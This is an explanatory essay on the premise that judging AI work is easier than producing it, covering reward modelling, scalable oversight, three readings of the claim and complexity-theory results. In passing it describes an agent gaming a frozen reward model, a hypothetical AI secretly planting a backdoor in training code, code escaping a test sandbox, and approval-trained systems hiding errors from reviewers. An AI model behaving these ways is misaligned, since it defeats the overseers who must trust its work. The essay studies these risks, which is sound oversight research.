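# Is judging easier than doing? The cost, capability and reliability versions of a premise in AI oversight

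## The claim that judging is easier than doing, and where it comes from

Research on how people can keep control of AI systems relies heavily on the premise that judging work is easier than producing it. Researchers usually word it as "evaluation is easier than generation" or "verification is easier than generation". Many everyday examples support it. Filling in a sudoku can take half an hour, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. Most people can say which of two phones they prefer, though almost nobody could build either. The premise matters for AI because people now give AI systems a great deal of work that they have no time to do, and some that they could not do at all. If judging is easier than doing, people can direct these systems by judging the results, but otherwise they are trusting work they cannot assess.

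A generator is the person or AI system that produces a piece of work, and a verifier is the person or AI system that judges whether the work is correct or good. The simplest verifier, as defined in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns either pass or reject. One person can be both generator and verifier, as when a programmer rereads her own code.

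### Where the judgments go

Developers depend on verifiers both to train an AI system and then to supervise it. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Atari games and chess provide a reward through a score or a winner, but answering emails and running a business do not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a paper mostly from the AI company DeepMind, proposed learning the reward from people. Users give feedback on what the system does, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback and then scores the system's further attempts.

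Teaching a system by judging its results is attractive because the user only has to recognise a good result, whereas teaching by demonstration requires being able to perform the task. The learning algorithm works out which actions led to the good result, so the system can end up better than its teachers. Leike and colleagues wanted to leave room for solutions like move 37 in one of the Go games played by DeepMind's program AlphaGo, a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

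The same arrangement makes the system only as good as its judge. Leike and colleagues reproduce a case from Atari games in which researchers trained a new agent against a frozen reward model. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the real game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a verifier: its verdicts should track the truth, checking a candidate should take far fewer resources than generating one, and a system that trains against the verifier should not be able to fool it systematically. According to the paper, only formally grounded domains, such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games, have verifiers that meet all three. Elsewhere developers use human raters, reward models and AI judges, all of which fail the third requirement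 when a system trains against them hard enough.

After training, the volume of work to supervise is also a problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, puts the company's share above 80 percent as of May 2026 and predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as the models write it.

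Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate unaided. Bodkin and colleagues compare two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, so the supervisor is short of time. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were defining it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, which leaves the supervisor short of skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, follows the later usage and describes techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. It adds that nobody has verified the AI systems that now do some of the overseeing. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case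 of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### The 2018 assumption

Leike and colleagues stated two assumptions that their proposal needed. The first was that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The second was that, for many of the tasks people want to solve, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If the second assumption is true, users can train agents to do what they could not do themselves, then use those agents to help judge the next, more capable ones. The paper calls this scheme recursive reward modelling.

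The paper did not fix what "easier" means. In the paper, the word could refer to the amount of labour, the effort or the number of insights a task takes, or to something like the formal notions of difficulty in computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. These measures can rank the same two tasks differently. A mathematician may take weeks to check a long proof line by line without needing a new insight, while the person who found the proof may have needed one very good idea and an afternoon.

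Judging can be easier than doing and still take too much work. One of the paper's examples is an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. Reading a novel takes far less work than writing one, but training would be impractical if the user had to read a whole novel to give each piece of feedback. The paper proposes giving the user assistants that summarise the plot or check the grammar.

Leike and colleagues also named a class of tasks for which the assumption fails, those with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. If an engineer asks whether a bridge design is safe and the answer is "yes", she has nothing to inspect and must do the analysis herself to find out whether the answer is right. Leike and colleagues thought the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because judging an explanation is typically easier than producing one. That is true only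 if the user can tell a sound explanation from one that is merely persuasive.

The word "outcomes" matters in Assumption 2 because it means the user judges what happened in the environment. Such evidence, which comes from running or using the work, is called outcome feedback. It differs from inspection, where the verifier only reads the work. A human observer still cannot judge some outcomes. The paper lists machine code, corporate networks, the internal activations of a neural network, and the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects arrive late.

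### The 2022 restatement

Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 paper, returned to the idea after moving to OpenAI, in a December 2022 blog post titled *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and OpenAI planned to build AI systems that could do alignment research. One of Leike's five reasons for thinking the plan could work was that evaluation is easier than generation. The 2018 paper had assumed this for "many tasks", but Leike now called it "a very general principle" and applied it to research. He argued that if AI systems did most of the generating, people could spend their time evaluating and make more progress than they would alone, even if the systems were somewhat worse at research than they were.

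Leike's post supports the principle with five kinds of example, starting with formal problems. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would imply that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

Leike's next example is sports and games, where spectators who could never play professionally can still see who is winning. Leike argues that competitions would not interest anyone otherwise. These spectators are much weaker than the players they judge, but they also have a scoreboard, and Leike concedes that evaluating a chess position can be hard.

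Leike argues that comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, both on specifications like memory and pixels and on vague qualities like how a phone feels in the hand. He also gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Buyers cannot tell whether a pill contains what the label promises without expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products flood the market.

For jobs, Leike argues that it would not be economical for employers to spend as much effort assessing employees as the employees spend working, so assessment must take less effort. If it carried no information, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that assess their employees should lose out to companies that don't. Leike does not claim that employers get a perfect signal, and the argument shows only that an assessment can be worth having even when it takes less effort than the work.

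His last example, academic research, is the closest to the use he had in mind and the only one with numbers. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write, while four reviewers spend three hours each judging it, or 12 hours in total. When the conference had separate committees review the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77 percent of the time, which Leike calls an "incredibly high agreement rate" for so little effort. The rate is less impressive given that two committees choosing a quarter of submissions at random would agree about 62 percent of the time. Committees can also agree and be wrong because they share a blind spot. And the reviewers are mostly researchers who write such papers themselves, so the example is evidence about how much time judging saves, but hardly any evidence about whether a weaker judge can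 assess stronger work.

The list also has a selection effect. Games that nobody can follow do not draw crowds, and firms do not hire for work whose value they cannot see at all. The activities on it survive partly because people can judge them, so they are a poor guide to how judging will go in a field where nobody has yet shown that it works.

### The exceptions

Leike lists cases where judging is harder than doing. Writing one's own signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but deciding whether some block of scrambled data was once a picture of a dog is very hard, and cryptography depends on this. When Leike repeated the point in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a listener objected that cryptography also has cases where judging is easier, since digital signatures are very hard to produce without the secret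 key and anyone can verify them. In cryptography, whether doing or judging is easier depends on who holds the secret key.

A more worrying exception is work designed to deceive. Go programs that play far better than any human still lose to simple exploits. Leike imagines an example in alignment research, where a malicious AI system writes the code for training another model and secretly controls the source of random numbers. This would let it plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later, and a reviewer who does not know the trick would approve the code.

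The remaining exception is evaluation without outcome feedback, where Leike leaves open whether evaluating code is easier than writing it if the evaluator may not run it. This restriction is realistic because an AI system might have written code that breaks out of its sealed test environment when run. He suggests that in such cases, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. The everyday examples rely on outcome feedback, such as a scoreboard or the experience of handling a phone, so this exception removes much of what makes them convincing.

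Leike concluded that the examples do not imply that the principle holds for alignment research, though he thought they pointed strongly that way. He added that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to generate, human researchers would be in trouble too, since whoever found a solution could not convince anyone else of it. That makes it less risky to rely on the premise, because every plan would suffer if it were false, but it is not evidence that the premise is true.

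### How far the idea has spread

People whose main interest is making AI more capable now use the same idea. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He is more even-handed than Leike about the exceptions, noting that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli that would take years to test. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the premise as the working basis of several current techniques, including generating many answers and keeping the best, but adds that checking is easy only after somebody has written the specification, a statement of what the work is supposed to achieve.

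Disagreement over this premise leads safety researchers to disagree on larger questions. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay by a sceptic, attributes a strong form of the premise to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It traces a wide difference in outlook to this point, because if verifying solutions is generally easy, then delegating work to AI is fundamentally viable. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, remains optimistic, but he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that current methods work partly because people can still read and understand what the models produce. His team had made little progress on hard tasks with no clear right answer, despite working on them for much of 2025.

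### One code review, three meanings

A code review shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. Suppose an AI agent submits 300 lines that change how an online shop retries failed payments, along with a short explanation and a set of passing tests. An engineer reads the change, approves it, and remarks that reviewing it was easier than writing it would have been. Anthropic's normal process is roughly the same. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton describes the company's model Claude as the primary creator and reviewer of its code, with human engineers keeping the final approval.

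She may mean that reviewing took less time. Writing the change would have taken her a day, and reading it took forty minutes. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what she did in those forty minutes. When she writes such code herself, she considers cases like a customer closing the browser halfway through a payment. If she skipped such cases in the review, she saved time by doing a smaller job.

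She may mean instead that she could not have written the change, perhaps because it relies on a way of locking database records that she has never used. She can still follow the explanation, run the tests and see that the shop no longer charges anyone twice. The question is then whether a person without the author's skill can tell a sound change from one with a subtle fault, and counting hours does not help to answer it.

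Or she may mean that she is more likely to judge the change correctly than to write it correctly herself. Suppose she would write a correct version seven times in ten and judge the agent's changes correctly nine times in ten. If nine in ten of the agent's changes are sound, a colleague who approved everything unread would also be right nine times in ten, while letting every faulty change through. When Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai service, it found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them, bugs that its own engineers had missed. To know how good that reviewer is, one would also need the share of sound changes that it wrongly flags.

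## Three versions of the claim: cost, capability and reliability

The engineer who found the payments change easier to review than to write could have meant that reviewing took less time, required less skill or succeeded more often. Researchers often call all three a "generation-verification gap". Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) object in *The Future of Facts* that the literature applies the term to very different settings without a shared vocabulary. They sort the gaps by subject into factual, computational and aesthetic ones. For oversight, it matters more whether the comparison is of time, skill or success rates, so this section separates the claim into those three versions.

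### Cost

According to the cost version, an agent working to a given standard of accuracy needs less time, money or computation to check a piece of work than to produce it. Let M(ε) be the least amount of the resource that the agent needs to make something that is wrong with probability at most ε. Let K(ε) be the least amount it needs to judge a finished piece of work with probability of error at most ε, whether the work is sound or faulty. The cost version is then K(ε) < M(ε). Both sides must use the same ε, because an agent can always use less of the resource on checking by tolerating more errors.

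Suppose a programmer takes half an hour to write a function and gets it right 95 times in 100. She can skim someone else's version in three minutes, but her skim catches only one faulty version in five. The skim takes a tenth of the time, but it isn't good evidence for the cost version unless we also know how long she would need to catch 95 percent of the faulty versions. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models checking with a curve of diminishing returns. In a common form of this curve, a worker who spends effort s catches an error with probability 1 − exp(−αs), where α is her skill at checking. If the programmer's checking time follows this curve, she needs about 40 minutes to catch 95 percent, which is longer than she takes to write the function. If the function took a day to write, the same 40 minutes would support the cost version.

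Huang and colleagues also assume that each further unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, since deeper checking means recomputing results or consulting a specialist. That would push the figure above 40 minutes. Their model also includes rework, which the cost version leaves out: a worker who detects an error has to do the task again. In the paper's default setting the AI system succeeds only 65 percent of the time, so a worker who caught every error would still redo 35 tasks in 100 in full.

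Economists often use similar terms for a different comparison. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare a machine's cost of producing work with a human's cost of verifying it. They argue that cheaper computing keeps lowering the machine's cost, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying can fall, so machines will do more than people can afford to check. That can happen even if the cost version of the claim is true of every person and every task. Suppose an analyst needs eight hours to write a market report and one hour to check one, and an AI system writes a hundred reports a day. Checking a report takes the analyst an eighth as long as writing one, but in an eight-hour day the analyst can check only eight reports, leaving 92 unchecked.

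### Capability

On the capability reading, an agent that could not have produced the work can still judge it accurately enough for the purpose. A generator does the work, a weaker verifier judges it, and the difference in their ability to do the task is the capability gap. The reading holds if the verifier's true positive rate (the share of sound work it accepts) and true negative rate (the share of faulty work it rejects) are both high enough for the use. The required rates vary widely, so the same person with the same skill can meet them in one job and fall short in another. Someone who picks songs for a playlist can let through plenty of bad ones, while someone who approves control software for a dam needs a true negative rate very close to one.

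"Could not have produced" also has to mean "could not have produced within a given budget". As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, any verifier yields a generator, because one can propose candidates and test each of them. At three seconds a try, a person can test every combination on a four-digit lock in a little over eight hours, but a twelve-digit lock would take about 95,000 years.

Guessing and testing also requires a nearly perfect verifier. Suppose one random candidate in a million is right, and the verifier wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a thousand. It will then accept about a thousand bad candidates for every good one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that when the verifier judges quality only approximately, as with creative writing, selecting with it raises the expected quality of the output but guarantees nothing. This is one reason a decent critic may be unable to produce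 a decent novel, even by writing many drafts and choosing the best.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a similar result for reward models that score an answer by the probability a language model gives it. Training can turn such a model into a verifier while raising the probability it gives to correct answers by no more than a constant factor. A model that almost never produced correct answers before this training may therefore almost never produce them afterwards. This shows that learning to verify does not require learning to generate, so the capability reading is at least coherent. How well a particular weak judge does against a particular strong generator has to be tested by experiment. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger language models make errors that are harder for verifiers to identify.

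### Reliability

In the reliability version, an agent judges answers correctly more often than it produces correct answers, after a deduction for guessing, since flipping a coin would get half of all yes-or-no verdicts right. If p is the share of its attempts that are right, and v is the share of its verdicts that are right after that deduction, the claim is v > p. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), a paper on training language models to criticise their own summaries, considers the objection that a model that understood the flaws in its answer could perhaps have avoided them. It replies that recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it.

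The result depends on what counts as an attempt. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen (2025) use the phrase "generation-verification gap" for nearly the opposite finding, that models often generate correct answers and then fail to pick them out. In their test, Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, answered each of a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions 100 times. It gave the right answer at least once for 82.8 percent of the questions, but its most frequent answer was right for only 45.5 percent.

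An attempt should mean the one answer that the agent would submit. If one right answer in 100 tries counts as a success, generating looks much easier than verifying, but a model can meet that standard by scattering its answers. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gave the right answer at least once for 95.2 percent of the questions, although its most frequent answer was right for only 30.7 percent.

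Another common measure is how much a verifier improves a generator's output. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f), where f is the generator, g is the verifier and J is the average quality of the answers. If f and g are the same model, the formula measures self-checking, and if g is weaker than f, it bears on the capability version. The formula is convenient, but a positive gap doesn't show that a model judges answers more accurately than it produces them. Suppose a model answers 80 questions in 100 correctly, then accepts 70 percent of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. It keeps 56 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so filtering raises its accuracy from 80 to about 85 percent. Yet only 66 of its 100 verdicts are right, compared with 80 of its 100 answers.

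| Reading | What it compares | What would refute it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One agent's spending on checking and on producing, at the same error rate | The agent has to spend as much to check to that standard as to produce | Whether a less able agent could check at all, and whether people can keep up with what machines produce |
| Capability | The accuracy of a verifier who could not have produced the work, and the accuracy that the use requires | The verifier falls short of the required accuracy however long it takes | What the check costs, and how wide a capability gap it can bridge |
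| Reliability | How often one agent's verdicts are right and how often its attempts are | Verdicts are no better than attempts after the deduction for guessing | The price of the verdicts, and their accuracy on a stronger agent's work |

### Cases where one holds and another fails

Suppose a physicist spends ten weeks writing an argument in string theory, and a colleague in the same field needs one week to review it to the standard of their own work. The cost version of the claim holds for these two, but a layperson could not review the argument however long they spent. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubts that average workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, could evaluate new string theory even with techniques for assisting human judges.

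The capability reading can be true when the cost reading is false. A mathematician might write a proof in a day, using software that expands every routine step. The resulting proof has 3,000 lines, each of which follows from earlier ones by an elementary rule. A novice who has learned the rules can check a line a minute and finish in fifty hours, but could never have found the proof.

Only the mathematician's case tests the cost version here, because the novice cannot write the proof at all. Checking every line by hand would take the mathematician fifty hours, as it would the novice, but writing the proof takes the mathematician a day, so checking takes longer than doing. The novice's check establishes that the last line follows from the premises, but the novice may not know whether that line states the intended theorem.

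When a laboratory checks a result by repeating the experiment, its verdicts can be more reliable than its own attempts without being cheaper. Suppose a single test of whether a compound kills a strain of bacteria is right eight times in ten. To check another group's claim, the laboratory runs the test five times and goes with the majority. If the tests' errors are independent, its verdict is right about 94 times in 100, compared with 80 for its usual single-test attempts. But five tests would have given it an equally accurate answer of its own, so checking cost as much as producing. This can happen only because the reliability version compares accuracy without accounting for spending. If an agent's verdicts are more accurate than its attempts for the same money, the cost version usually follows, since the agent would have to pay more to make its attempts as accurate.

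The programmer's skim takes only three minutes, but it establishes none of the three readings of the claim. She catches only a fifth of the faulty versions of the code, so even if she never rejects a sound one, her balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) is 60 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the code she writes herself is right 95 percent of the time.

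Finally, a model that judges its own answers reliably may still judge a stronger model's answers poorly. Song and colleagues tested pairs of models and found that the gain from filtering the generator's answers grew with the verifier's ability and shrank as the generator became more able. Good results from self-checking therefore do not carry over to supervising a stronger model.

### What every version leaves unstated

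None of the three versions is true or false until someone specifies which tasks it covers. Checking even a single piece of work can involve several tasks. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes a customer who outsources part of an app and gets back a large chunk of C code. It is much easier for the customer to check whether the feature works than whether the code has security holes.

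*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge, as when people see that a picture contains a bus without being able to state the rule they use. The difficult tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and more human review of those may repeat the mistake.

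The difficulty of judging work depends as much on its source as on the task. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". A verifier's accuracy is always relative to a particular source of errors, and it can fall sharply when that source changes. An honest colleague's mistakes fall more or less anywhere, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train a system to win human approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

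A producer can also stick to techniques that she understands, while a reviewer has to assess whatever she is given. The reviewer's job is easier if she is allowed to reject anything unclear, because she then has to decide only whether the work is plainly sound. But her true positive rate is lower, since she also rejects sound work that she cannot follow.

A certificate is extra material, such as a proof, that makes an answer easier to check. It can make an otherwise infeasible check trivial. In linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, the solver can supply a certificate that no better plan exists. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* says that a powerful computer might find such a solution and a phone could verify it. The post adds that showing a problem has no solution is typically harder, though a certificate is sometimes available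 for that too.

The extra material takes time to prepare. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei observes that an answer key or a good set of test cases, prepared in advance, makes checking fast. If the tests take five hours to write and a second to run, writing them is well worth the time for ten thousand submissions but not for one. Claims about the effort of checking often include the time to run the tests but omit the time to write them.

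The comparison between judging and doing also changes when the judge can try out the result. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, although building it takes a team of engineers many years. A layperson who uses the site learns that it works for one user on one day, but not whether it stores passwords safely.

Outcomes can also be too coarse to show which part of the work was bad. In another case from *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that will launch only once and will fail if any part is bad. After a failed launch, the worker who made one small connector still does not know whether it was at fault. Some outcomes come too late to use. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI system wrongly judged safe may reveal the mistake only after its developers have deployed it.

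It also matters whether the verifier has to say that a piece of work is correct or only that it is better than another. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that most household goods, from keyboards to refrigerators, are bad in ways that buyers do not notice and would have paid to avoid. A buyer may pick the better of two refrigerators and still take home a bad one, because both have a flaw the buyer never thought to look for.

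A commenter on the essay replied that the claim at issue is only that, for many tasks, evaluating someone else's work takes less effort than doing work of the same quality oneself. That is close to the cost reading, and the household goods refute it only if building a better refrigerator is easier than spotting the flaw. They are evidence against the capability reading where the unnoticed flaws are the ones that matter.

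### Where Leike's five examples belong

The examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* support different versions of the claim. Formal problems, such as finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, support the cost version best. The same computer does both the finding and the checking, and because the check is exact, the two can be compared fairly at equal error. These problems also support the reliability version, because a search with a time limit often finds nothing, while the check of a proposed solution is always right. They support the capability version in a narrow sense, with computing power in place of skill, because a much weaker machine can do the checking. All of this applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check once supplied.

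Sports and games support the capability version, but only with outcome feedback and only for the question of who is ahead. In Leike's examples, spectators judge this in the strategy game StarCraft by the players' units and economies, and in football by the score and which half the ball is mostly in. Judging whether a particular move was right is harder. The examples show little about cost, since watching a whole football match takes as long as playing it.

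The phone example in Leike's list also supports the capability version when buyers judge which of two phones is better, or judge qualities they notice in use, such as battery life. It supports none of the three versions when they judge a phone's security. It doesn't support the cost version at all, since hardly any buyer could build a phone at any price.

Evidence from employment gives the three versions the least support. Leike's economic argument shows at most that judging with less effort than the work takes can beat chance. The cost version requires those judgments to be as accurate as the work, and the argument gives no reason to think they are. Some managers assess specialists whose jobs they could not do, which would support the capability version if anyone knew how accurate those assessments were. These managers usually rely on outcomes such as sales or finished projects.

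Academic research does not establish the cost reading, even though peers review in hours what took their colleagues months. Leike's evidence is agreement between committees, which does not measure how often they are right, so the hours of reviewing cannot be compared with the months of writing at a common ε. The example has almost no bearing on the capability reading, because the reviewers are the authors' peers, and none on the reliability reading, because nobody compared the reviewers' verdicts with the quality of their own papers.

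## What complexity theory says about finding and checking

Of Leike's five examples, formal problems best support the cost version, and many defenders of the premise start from them. Computational complexity theory defines finding and checking exactly. Its results support a narrower claim than people usually draw from them, and some of its examples are evidence against the premise.

### A small problem, solved and checked

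The task in the 3-SAT problem is to set each of several variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. A clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The table lists six clauses on the variables a, b, c and d, and shows whether each clause is true under a proposed solution in which a and c are true and b and d are false.

| Clause | Why the proposed solution satisfies it |
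|---|---|
| a or b or not d | a is true |
| a or not b or c | a is true |
| a or not c or d | a is true |
| b or c or d | c is true |
| not a or b or not d | d is false |
| not b or not c or not d | b is false |

Finding the solution takes longer. If someone starts with all four variables false and works through the 16 combinations, changing d fastest and a slowest, the search fails ten times before it reaches the solution. The all-false combination breaks the fourth clause, and making only d true breaks the first. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, but checking a proposed solution to 1,200 clauses takes at most 3,600 lookups. Programs called SAT solvers search far more efficiently, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every formula.

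Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* explains the two classes of problem that theorists compare. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than n^k for some constant k, where n is the size of the problem. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

More exactly, a yes-or-no question is in NP if there is a fast checker V that meets two conditions. When the answer for an input x is "yes", some short certificate w makes V(x, w) accept. When the answer is "no", V rejects every w. For 3-SAT, the input is the list of clauses and the certificate is the row of true and false values.

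### What P ≠ NP would establish

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution. If it is true, 3-SAT is one of them, because a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose a Facebook engineer has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a significantly faster way than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. If a colleague hands over a list of 300 names, the engineer can check it by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

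A proof of P ≠ NP would establish the cost version of the claim for such problems, but only in the worst case. It would show that every fast method fails on some inputs, though those inputs might never come up in practice. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could hold while SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. P = NP could also be true but the algorithm too slow to use. A company therefore couldn't use either result to estimate how much time its reviewers will save.

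A proof that P ≠ NP would also add little to the capability and reliability versions. A weak machine can check a proposed 3-SAT solution quickly and without error whether or not P = NP, so the conjecture has no bearing on how a fallible judge performs.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. The closest recent result is the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI announced within hours of each other in November. Both proofs concern the permanent of a table of numbers, which is calculated like the determinant but without the minus signs. They show that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute it in a polynomial number of steps. As Computational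 Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, such methods may be much weaker than ordinary computation, so the result does not settle P versus NP.

### A smaller gap than experts believed

Even if P ≠ NP, we still wouldn't know how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed an answer in 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. Roughly, each extra variable would multiply the work by a fixed factor.

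An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm solves a formula with n variables and m clauses in time (n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent of 2 shrinks as a share of n, but very slowly. It is about two thirds of n when n is 2^100 and about 13 percent of n when n is 2^10,000, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant factor hidden by the O.

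Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation of ETH. An internal Claude model found the core of it with no human input. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a later 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that uses only elementary methods.

The algorithm doesn't make 3-SAT easier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large. The algorithm also doesn't speed up problems like finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

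A gap between finding and checking can therefore be real but smaller than experts believed. Researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis over 27 years. They were wrong about how fast the computation needed for searching must grow, although the error makes no difference on any existing machine.

### Claims that nothing is wrong

If we add the clauses "not a or not b or c" and "not a or not c or d" to the six in the example, each of the 16 combinations breaks at least one clause, so the formula has no solution. No single row of four values can prove this. The obvious proof lists all 16 combinations with a clause that each one breaks, but for 300 variables that list would be impossibly long. Some formulas without solutions have shorter proofs, but most theorists believe that no proof system has short proofs for all of them.

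The claim that a formula has a solution is about one combination of values, while the claim that it has no solution is about all of them. Similarly, showing that a program has a security hole takes one input that triggers it, and that input is the certificate, but the claim that the program has no hole covers every input. A reviewer who approves code for a bank or a power station is making this second claim, and P ≠ NP does not imply that it can be checked efficiently. Interactive proofs, in which the checker questions whoever makes the claim, can handle some claims of this kind, and proposals for AI debate build on them.

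### Wentworth's argument

Alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that people misread P versus NP as support for a general principle that checking is easier than finding. They have in mind problems such as solving equations or guessing a password, where a solution is hard to find and easy to check. These problems are all in NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP therefore supports only the claim that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy. Wentworth thinks P ≠ NP is probably true, and in a later comment he put the chance that P = NP at 10 to 15 percent.

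Wentworth used programs that halt, or eventually stop running, to show that checking can be harder than finding in other cases. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. If a verifier has to judge arbitrary programs, the example counts against all three versions of the claim. Checking takes more work than producing, no judge is good enough, and anyone will succeed more often at writing a halting program than at judging whether other people's programs halt.

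However, the example compares writing one program of the writer's choice with checking any program someone might submit. Programs as simple as the one that prints "hello" are easy to check, since a verifier can safely accept any program that has no loops and never calls itself. If the verifier knows the writer's method and the method is simple, she can run it and see whether it produces the submitted program.

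Two examples from cryptography avoid this objection because the writer makes a secret random choice. The first uses a semiprime, which is the product of two primes. A laptop can quickly pick two random 300-digit primes and multiply them. A verifier who receives only the product has no known practical way to confirm that it is a semiprime, because that seems to require factoring it.

The other example uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to reverse. The task is to produce the hash of a 100-digit prime. The solver picks a prime, keeps it secret and hashes it. The verifier sees only the hash and has to decide whether it came from a 100-digit prime. The hash must be longer than the prime. If it were much shorter, nearly every possible hash would come from some 100-digit prime, and the verifier could simply say yes.

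In both cases the writer withholds something that would make checking easy. Given the two factors, the verifier can multiply them and quickly test that each is prime, and given the original prime, she can repeat the hash. Mathematicians can also construct certificates which show that a number is semiprime without revealing its factors. The examples therefore refute the cost version for results delivered without supporting material, and they give a buyer good reason to ask for that material as part of the job. Asking for it helps with AI systems only if the reasoning a system provides is enough to establish its answer.

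### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano replied that most people's belief in the premise comes from everyday delegation rather than complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

He treated the halting example as a problem of borderline cases. A person asked to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one that is twelve inches tall. A judge given a pile 6.0000001 inches tall would need very precise instruments to measure it, but she can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a customer who asked for a program that halts can reject one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic.

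This reply supports the cost version when the verifier may reject unclear work. She loses little by rejecting sound work if the generator can easily supply a clearer version, as with the sand. But she loses a lot if the best available work is hard to follow, as a new proof or an unusual chip design may be, because she then has to do without it.

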